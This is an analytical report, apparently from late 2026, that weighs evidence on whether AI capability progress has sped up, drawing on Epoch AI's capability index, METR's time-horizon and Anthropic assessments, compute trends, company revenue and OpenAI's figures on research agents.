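The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which did not have to meet. A third included a breakpoint only if adding one improved the BIC. The remaining five bent upwards smoothly, some gently and some so sharply that they reached infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI's earlier test had not compared the break with any smooth curve.

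For each curve, the procedure was:

1. Fit it to the data up to a cut-off date. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024.
2. Use it to predict the scores over the next six months, and measure the typical error.
3. Add one more data point to the fit, and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors.

A curve with too many parameters can fit noise in the old data, but this doesn't help it predict the new data, where the noise will be different. Epoch AI chose the six-month period before comparing the curves, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable result.

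The four measures were the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three, and the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their trend was two to three times as steep.

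Other curves did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI checked which ones were close to the best by removing single data points or blocks of them and seeing whether the ranking changed. Several of the upward-bending curves remained close to the best, so the study supports an acceleration much more firmly than it supports any particular shape or growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of slope.

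The three positive results are not independent, because the ECI includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index and all three measures cover many of the same models. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have known that a new kind of model would arrive in September and need its own trend.

### How frequent releases can look like faster progress

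Companies now release models much more often than they did in 2023, and this can make progress look faster in several ways.

A shorter delay between building a model and releasing it can make progress appear to speed up. Suppose that the best models inside AI companies improve steadily by 12 points a year. If companies release one model a year, the best public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind. If they release one every two months, it is on average one month old and 1 point behind. If companies moved from the first schedule to the second over a year, the public frontier would gain an extra 5 points and rise by 17 that year, although the underlying pace was still 12. Users would get better models sooner, but the public frontier would go back to rising by 12 points a year once the new schedule was in place.

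Luck also matters more when there are more models. Measured scores contain random errors, and the frontier consists of the highest scores. If two models are equally capable and their scores have a typical error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1 point too high on average. With ten such models, the highest will be about 3 points too high. A growing number of models can therefore raise the record even if none of them is more capable. Once the number of models stops growing, the error in the record stops growing too, and the slope returns to normal.

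Frequent releases also give a period more weight in an ordinary fit. Epoch AI's breakpoint test used six frontier models from the 28 months before the break and 11 from the 20 months after it, so the later period had more influence despite being shorter.

Epoch AI tried to allow for these problems in the April study by preparing the data in four ways:

- It used every model that set a record, on its release date.
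- It used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- It recorded the best available score on every day, carrying each record forward until the next one.
- It drew straight lines between records and took a value for every day.

The last version best handles the delay in the example above. The releases on either side of a gap both lie on the true trend, so a line between them has the right slope however long the gap is. Because interpolated values are not independent, Epoch AI removed whole blocks of days rather than single days when it tested the rankings of the curves.

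The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions. More frequent releases may have exaggerated the acceleration, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. None of the versions removes the effect of luck, because lucky scores remain in the data.

### What time horizons add

METR's time horizon, which has results going back to 2019, is a partial check. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is much shorter when calculated from recent models only.

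| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new-task figure for 2019 to 2025 uses the old results for the earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

On the new tasks, the time horizon grew an estimated 3.6-fold a year over the full period and 17-fold a year since 2024. The full period includes 2024 and 2025, so comparing the years before 2024 with those since would show an even larger change.

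However, the choice of tasks changes these figures by almost as much as some of the disputed accelerations. With mostly the same models, the new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

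Estimates of the speed-up therefore vary. Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up, with a break in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original paper for a possible change in the doubling time from seven months to four, which would be a 75% speed-up. Comparing the period since 2024 with the whole period, the table above implies 80% on the old tasks and 120% on the new ones. All of these estimates show acceleration, but they rely on nearly the same models.

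Independent writers have also tested METR's figures. To check whether the change in trend could be a fluke, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compared a single straight line with one that bends, and found that the BIC clearly favoured the bend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the new data and found that they explained the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The results are compatible, because data can show that growth has sped up without showing how it will continue. METR itself had found that steady exponential growth fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did.

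A bend could be an artefact of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so time horizons grew easily across that range. Frontier models crossed it at about the right time to explain a bend. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 on the new tasks, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024 on the old ones.

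But growth didn't slow once models left the easy stretch, as it should have if this were the main cause. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, an average doubling time of less than four months.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that accounts for the uneven difficulty of the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the published trend.

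Much of the recent growth in time horizons seems to depend on models' ability to reason step by step while they work. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of frontier models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found that these horizons doubled about every 373 days (interval 167 to 691). Even the fast end of that interval is slower than METR's estimate of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023.

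### A jump, a new slope, or narrower training?

The arrival of reasoning models could have caused a one-time jump in capability, after which progress continued at the old pace, or it could have made progress faster.

In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to ten non-reasoning frontier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

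If reasoning had only caused a one-off jump, the gap between the two lines would have stayed at 4.7 points. Instead, it had grown to 18 points by June 2026, with the reasoning line at 162 and the older line, extended to the same date, at 144. About a quarter of that gap comes from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

The two lines also help to explain why the breakpoint test put the break in spring 2024, months before the first reasoning model. They cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards. A test that forces its lines to meet will tend to put the break near that crossing, because it can't represent a jump directly. The estimated date is therefore not evidence that something important happened in April.

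However, the contrast between 14 and 6 probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the slope of 6 averages a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress. The non-reasoning record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points in the 12 months to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of reasoning models.

Two explanations are plausible. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other models took a year to catch up. In that case, the true older trend was steeper than 6 points a year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 8.3 points a year from data that includes models from before GPT-4. Or progress may have sped up in early 2024 for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as better training data or stronger competition. Ten models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

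The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. As Epoch AI points out, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power for each answer. Trends in benchmark scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

Reinforcement learning raises the most serious doubt about how general the acceleration was. It depends on graded attempts, and in mathematics and programming a computer can grade huge numbers of them cheaply. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on those two subjects. Developers may have found a way to make models improve much faster at work a computer can check, while progress continued at the old pace in work that requires human judgement.

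WeirdML complicates this explanation because it showed no acceleration, even though a computer can check its answers too. If Epoch AI is right that the benchmark's unusual conditions are the reason, progress may have sped up only on tasks that resemble the ones models practise on, a narrower set than mathematics and code in general. The WeirdML record from before reasoning models is too short to tell whether this is true.

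The evidence supports a lasting increase in the pace of progress on mathematics, software and similar reasoning tests, probably by a factor between 1.3 and 3. It is much less clear whether progress on other abilities sped up in 2024. To find out, researchers would need a benchmark of tasks that are hard to check automatically, with scores for models from GPT-4 onwards and enough range to separate all of them. Epoch AI says the main limitation of its study is the lack of benchmarks that cover so many generations of models.

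## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since about October 2025 than in the year and a half before. It is less clear that the whole frontier has sped up. Public ECI scores stayed close to their earlier trend until November 2026, and Google DeepMind reported in October that its own index was rising at a steady rate.

### The Mythos jump

The first sign of a new acceleration came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and this line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That is about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

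At least three explanations fit the single outlier equally well, so it cannot show which one is correct. They differ only in their predictions for later models. The table shows how far above the old trend line later models would score under each explanation, in AECI points.

| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky score or a temporary lead | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
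| A one-time jump, then the old pace | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| A steeper slope since October 2025 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 |

Even if the slope did change, one model's score is not enough to determine by how much, because the estimate depends on when the change began. If it began in October 2025, Anthropic's frontier would have had to rise by 25.2 points a year to gain the extra 5.8 points in six months, which is 1.9 times the earlier slope. If it began in January 2026, the same score implies a slope 2.7 times the earlier one.

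In April there were good reasons to suspect luck or a one-time jump. Mythos Preview's score had a wide margin of error. The model also cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests that it was much larger. A developer that makes an unusually big increase in size gets some of its future gains early but can't keep making such increases. Opus 4.7, a smaller model from the same month, showed no such gain, which fits this explanation. However, Anthropic leaves Opus 4.7 out of its slope calculation because it did not beat Mythos Preview and so was not a frontier model.

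Later models' scores make a steeper slope more likely. In figures Kaplan published in December, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on the AECI, and Claude Fable 5.2, released five months later, scored 179.4. That is a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 5.7 at the old pace. But errors in the two scores could account for much of the extra 3.8 points.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on far more data. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews.

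METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The three models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October.

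These three models matter more than the small change from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. As thezvi points out, one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single step at Mythos and no change of pace before or after it. That argument is hard to reconcile with models that continue to pull away from the old line. However, outsiders cannot test these three models.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out uncertainty about the method, because a confidence interval only shows how much an estimate might vary by chance if the method is right. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

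#### The wider judgement

METR also drew on the interviews and internal data, as well as the AECI, to conclude that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be checked. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period starts at about the time of the ECI's 2024 breakpoint, so this acceleration would come on top of the earlier one.

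Most of the METR staff on the project reached this view despite prior reasons to doubt it. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so they would have expected a clear acceleration only if some other input had grown remarkably fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview was just an unusually large model. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025. Some disagreement remained within the team, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

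METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. It might be overestimating the acceleration because:

- the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify;
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison;
- causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks.

The AECI might be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. Further automation of research could also speed up progress again. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the scores used to estimate the new slope are imprecise.

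#### What the redactions hide

METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

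Readers can compare METR's published AECI estimate, at least roughly, with other public figures. METR's wider judgement of "about twice" rests partly on redacted evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, which is a reason not to count it as extra confirmation.

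METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. That decision adds no new measurement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before it told investors, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

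#### The lower figure for all developers

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two interpretations of this difference, which support opposite conclusions.

One possibility is that the index underrated Anthropic's models in 2025. Part of the later rise would then be a correction, and 1.9 would overstate Anthropic's acceleration.

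The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic had the highest ECI score in the summer of 2024, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every record from that September until June 2026. If tuning inflated those two companies' scores, the combined frontier would have risen too steeply before October 2025, so any later acceleration would look smaller than it was and 1.4 would be too low.

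### What the public index shows

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, offers a check that does not depend on Anthropic's internal data. Epoch AI fitted this trend line to data from 1 September 2026. The next table compares the highest public ECI score with the line on several dates.

| Date | Highest score | Model | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.1 | −1.0 |
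| 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| 27 August 2026 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 (no new record) | 165.0 | −2.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | 174 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new frontier model on that date runs from 164.4 to 173.9, so the score is at the upper edge. If the old trend still held, about one new frontier model in 20 would score above the interval. Bogaart and colleagues noted in Epoch AI's newsletter that the model had beaten the earlier trend.

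However, Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from the Bayesian edition of the index, while the line was fitted to an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the line in September, but its score had risen by 3 points by November. If Fable 5.2's score includes the same shift, it would have been about 171 on the September scale, only 3 points above the line and well inside the interval. Refitting the line to the new edition would remove this uncertainty.

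GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached about the same level, so the high score is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. But two models released close together are not enough to tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

The earlier scores provide weak evidence of acceleration. A straight line fitted to the seven reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to October 2025 rises by 12.7 points a year. A line fitted to the six that set records from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by 17.4 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4. But the difference between the slopes is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence at best, and choosing the dividing date after the fact weakens it further.

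The result also depends on stopping in June. No model beat Claude Fable 5 for the rest of the summer, and a line fitted only to record-setting models is unaffected by such a pause. Over the 12 months to the end of August 2026, the record rose by 12.5 points, slightly less than the trend, so the index showed no acceleration at that point. By mid-November, the 12-month gain was about 24 points, or 21 after allowing for the change of edition. Confirming a new slope will take more data, because the 12-month gain can change this much in less than three months.

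### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and investment, much as sceptics had explained Mythos Preview in April. The explanation is reasonable, but a single high score is equally consistent with a steeper trend. Google DeepMind will need to see whether its next few models return to the earlier trend.

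The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. AI could account for a large share of the progress without making it faster, if gains from other sources have become harder to find. The pace may also have changed between the two statements. But the October statement is better evidence about pace because it describes a steady trend measured by the index, while the November one is an executive's opinion about causes and came without new index figures.

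### Why one developer and the frontier can differ

Anthropic could have doubled its pace while the industry's best models improved only slightly faster than before, for example by catching up with competitors. The table below uses Epoch AI's public scores to compare Anthropic's best model with the best from any developer. It covers two periods, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and from then to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

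| | June 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 13.3 points a year | 22.4 points a year | 1.69 |
| Best public model from any developer | 15.7 points a year | 18.0 points a year | 1.15 |

Both rows use the same benchmarks and dates. Anthropic had the best model at the start, fell 3 points behind by September 2025, and was back in front by June 2026, which lowered its first slope and raised its second. Some of its acceleration therefore came from catching up, which can't continue once a developer has taken the lead. This supports METR's concern that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Each slope depends only on the first and last models of its period, so the exact ratios matter less than the gap between them.

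Fable 5.2's score is harder to explain as catching up, because Anthropic was already close to the frontier and the model beat the previous record by 5 points. If Anthropic keeps extending its lead, the frontier's slope will be the same as Anthropic's own.

The AECI and the ECI use different benchmarks, so one can show acceleration when the other doesn't, even for the same models. Three Claude models suitable for comparison appear in both Kaplan's figures and Epoch AI's table.

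| Index | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 130 | 140.5 | 169.9 | 1.5 |
| ECI | 130 | 141.8 | 162.5 | 0.9 |

On the AECI, Anthropic's progress sped up by about half after February 2025, while on the ECI it slowed slightly. The dates and models are the same, so the difference must come from the benchmarks and how each index is fitted. Anthropic's extra tests may include more hard tasks, which would let the AECI pick up gains that don't appear in the ECI. They may also favour the kinds of work that Anthropic trains its models to do, in which case the AECI would be a good guide to Anthropic's progress towards its own aims but a poor guide to general capability.

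Google DeepMind's index, which uses a third set of benchmarks, shows progress continuing at a steady rate. Google DeepMind may not have sped up, or these benchmarks may be less sensitive to the capabilities that have improved fastest elsewhere.

METR could include Anthropic's internal models, but the ECI covers only models that outsiders can test. Kaplan's figures include an internal model from November 2026 that scored 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, that lead equals six months of progress.

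A public index can exaggerate progress when release delays shrink, and it would understate how fast the best models are improving if delays grew. Adding unreleased models to a series of released ones can also exaggerate progress if the analyst dates the unreleased models from the end of training and the others from their release. The newest models then appear too early, which makes the end of the line too steep. With a delay of two months, this would add about 2 points at the old pace.

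METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers doesn't resolve the question either, because METR's access covered only Anthropic. If OpenAI's unreleased models have pulled further ahead of its public ones, the whole frontier could be accelerating without any public index showing it yet.

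## Do compute, revenue and real-world work confirm the trend?

Compute, revenue and real-world work confirm that AI is improving quickly, but not that progress has sped up since late 2025. Growth in sales of AI chips has slowed since 2023. Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose sharply in early 2026, then slowed again. AI agents (models that use tools to carry out whole tasks) complete more real work than they did in the spring, but the records are too short to compare the pace of improvement before and after October 2025.

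### Why agreement between the curves adds little

Compute, capability and revenue rise together partly because each helps increase the next. Developers spend investors' money on chips, and the added compute makes their models more capable. Customers pay more for better models, and the extra revenue attracts more investment.

Anthropic's finances show how closely compute and revenue are connected. The company earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that it has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. Some of Anthropic's funding comes from its own suppliers. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026)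 lists the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the investors in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares.

The curves also started from the same favourable conditions. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, huge amounts of text were digital, and most office work was done on computers. AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, an average of about fivefold a year. The curves could have risen together on this scale without AI speeding up its own development.

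Series that rise over the same years correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Shared causes create a further problem, because a burst of investment can push every series above its trend at once. If n series are equally good indicators of the pace of progress, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent series. With an invented correlation of 0.8, four series are worth about 1.2. If each series alone favoured an acceleration by odds of 3 to 1, four independent ones would together give odds of 81 to 1, but these four would give only about 3.6 to 1. Adding more series of the same kind would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25.

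Rising revenue is good evidence that the gains extend beyond benchmarks, because customers would have little reason to pay more for models that developers had only trained to pass the tests. It is weak evidence about the exact pace of progress.

### Compute has not followed the same path

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster, so capability doesn't simply follow the latest chip sales. Developers may have improved their methods, used a larger share of the chips for their best models, or taken time to make full use of the chips they bought in 2023.

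Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run agents much better (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026). It expects this growth to slow. A single year's figure cannot show whether growth was already speeding up or slowing down.

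The price of computing power helps show whether demand is growing faster than supply. Todd reports that it used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. In theory, the price should move towards the value of the work that one more AI worker could do. An H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and, by Todd's estimate, could run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, so the price had room to rise much further. But the price can rise because models have become more useful or because chips are scarce, and Todd treats the rise as something to watch, not as proof of acceleration.

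Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent acceleration comes from spending. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. Both findings can be true, because a developer can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But if Imas and Garicano are right, AI's own contribution explains less of the acceleration.

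### How steady growth can add up to accelerating revenue

Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, its annualized growth was eightfold. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates.

Suppose that firm A starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while firm B starts with 1 and grows tenfold.

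| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | B's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% | 4.1-fold |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 22% | 4.9-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 45% | 6.4-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 70% | 8.0-fold |

The total's growth is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year, so it rises with B's share. On a log scale, the slope of the total increases at a rate of

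s(1 − s)(r_B − r_A)²

where s is B's share and r_A and r_B are the slopes of the two firms' own lines. This can never be negative, so a sum of steady exponentials can only bend upwards. The bend is sharpest when s is 50%, which is when the smaller firm catches up with the larger one.

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in the first half of 2026, so this effect should have been near its strongest then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and that the two companies' combined rate had reached $30 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI had grown exactly 3.5-fold and Anthropic exactly tenfold, the total would have grown about 4.5-fold in 2025, close to the 4.7-fold that Todd found. If both rates had also held in 2024, when Anthropic's share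 was smaller, the total would have grown about 3.9-fold that year. The changing mix of companies therefore explains a rise from about 3.9-fold to 4.5-fold, less than half of the actual rise from 3.2-fold to 4.7-fold.

The same calculation gives 5.5-fold growth for 2026, well below the eightfold rate of the early months. The difference came mainly from a real surge at Anthropic, whose run rate more than tripled in the first quarter. Tripling every quarter would mean 81-fold growth in a year, but Todd thought that pace was unlikely to last because there was not enough compute.

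#### What happened next

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for each quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's for the first nine months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Together, these figures give approximate totals for each quarter.

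| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth on the previous quarter | Equivalent growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7bn | $4.7bn | $10.4bn | – | – |
| Second | $6.7bn | $11.6bn | $18.3bn | 76% | 9.6-fold |
| Third | $10bn | $17bn | $27bn | 48% | 4.8-fold |

By the third quarter, combined growth had returned to about its 2025 pace. Both companies grew by just under 50%, so each company's share of the total no longer affected the combined growth rate.

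Growth appears to have slowed further in more recent figures. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's rose from a little over $40 billion in late August to the $50 billion it quoted to investors in October. The combined total grew by about a quarter in two to three months, equivalent to 2.4- to 3.8-fold a year. This is a rough estimate because the dates don't match exactly. OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would mean its own growth had picked up markedly.

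This slowdown does not show that models are improving more slowly. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply, which can hold revenue back even while usage grows. For this reason, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are a better measure than revenue, though a company that sells tokens cheaply looks better on that measure.

The combined figures also mix two accounting methods. Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to Financial Express. This gives Anthropic more weight in the total than it would have under OpenAI's method, which exaggerates the effect of its surge and later slowdown.

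### What agents do inside OpenAI

Revenue shows that customers find models worth paying for, but not how much work the models complete. OpenAI has begun to publish figures on this from its own research staff. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
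|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of those involving building research infrastructure.

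Because of this spread, the overall success rate can change without any change in the models. If 30% of the tasks were monitoring and 70% were difficult coding, agents would succeed 41% of the time. With an even split, they would succeed 52% of the time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

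Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Infobae reports that each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. But these figures measure usage, and agents can run for many hours without producing anything useful.

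OpenAI's capability scores have risen much more slowly than that. On its own version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. The difference may not reflect an acceleration, because OpenAI's version uses different benchmarks and, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives its models higher scores than the original does.

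OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The compute answer implies that they thought a team with agents and 70% of its compute would do about as well as one with all its compute and no agents. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than the growth in agent use might suggest.

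Research output is just as hard to separate from its inputs. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) showed the most experiments per active experimenter since records began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its compute supply had also grown significantly, which would let researchers run more experiments even without better agents.

### From finished projects to software releases

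The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects and measures the share on which its work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In July 2026, thezvi's *AI #175* noted a sharp rise with Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

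This is the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond tasks a computer can grade. It cannot show whether those gains came faster than earlier ones, because the index did not exist during the earlier period, when almost every model would have scored near zero. It is also not separate evidence from the ECI, which now includes it.

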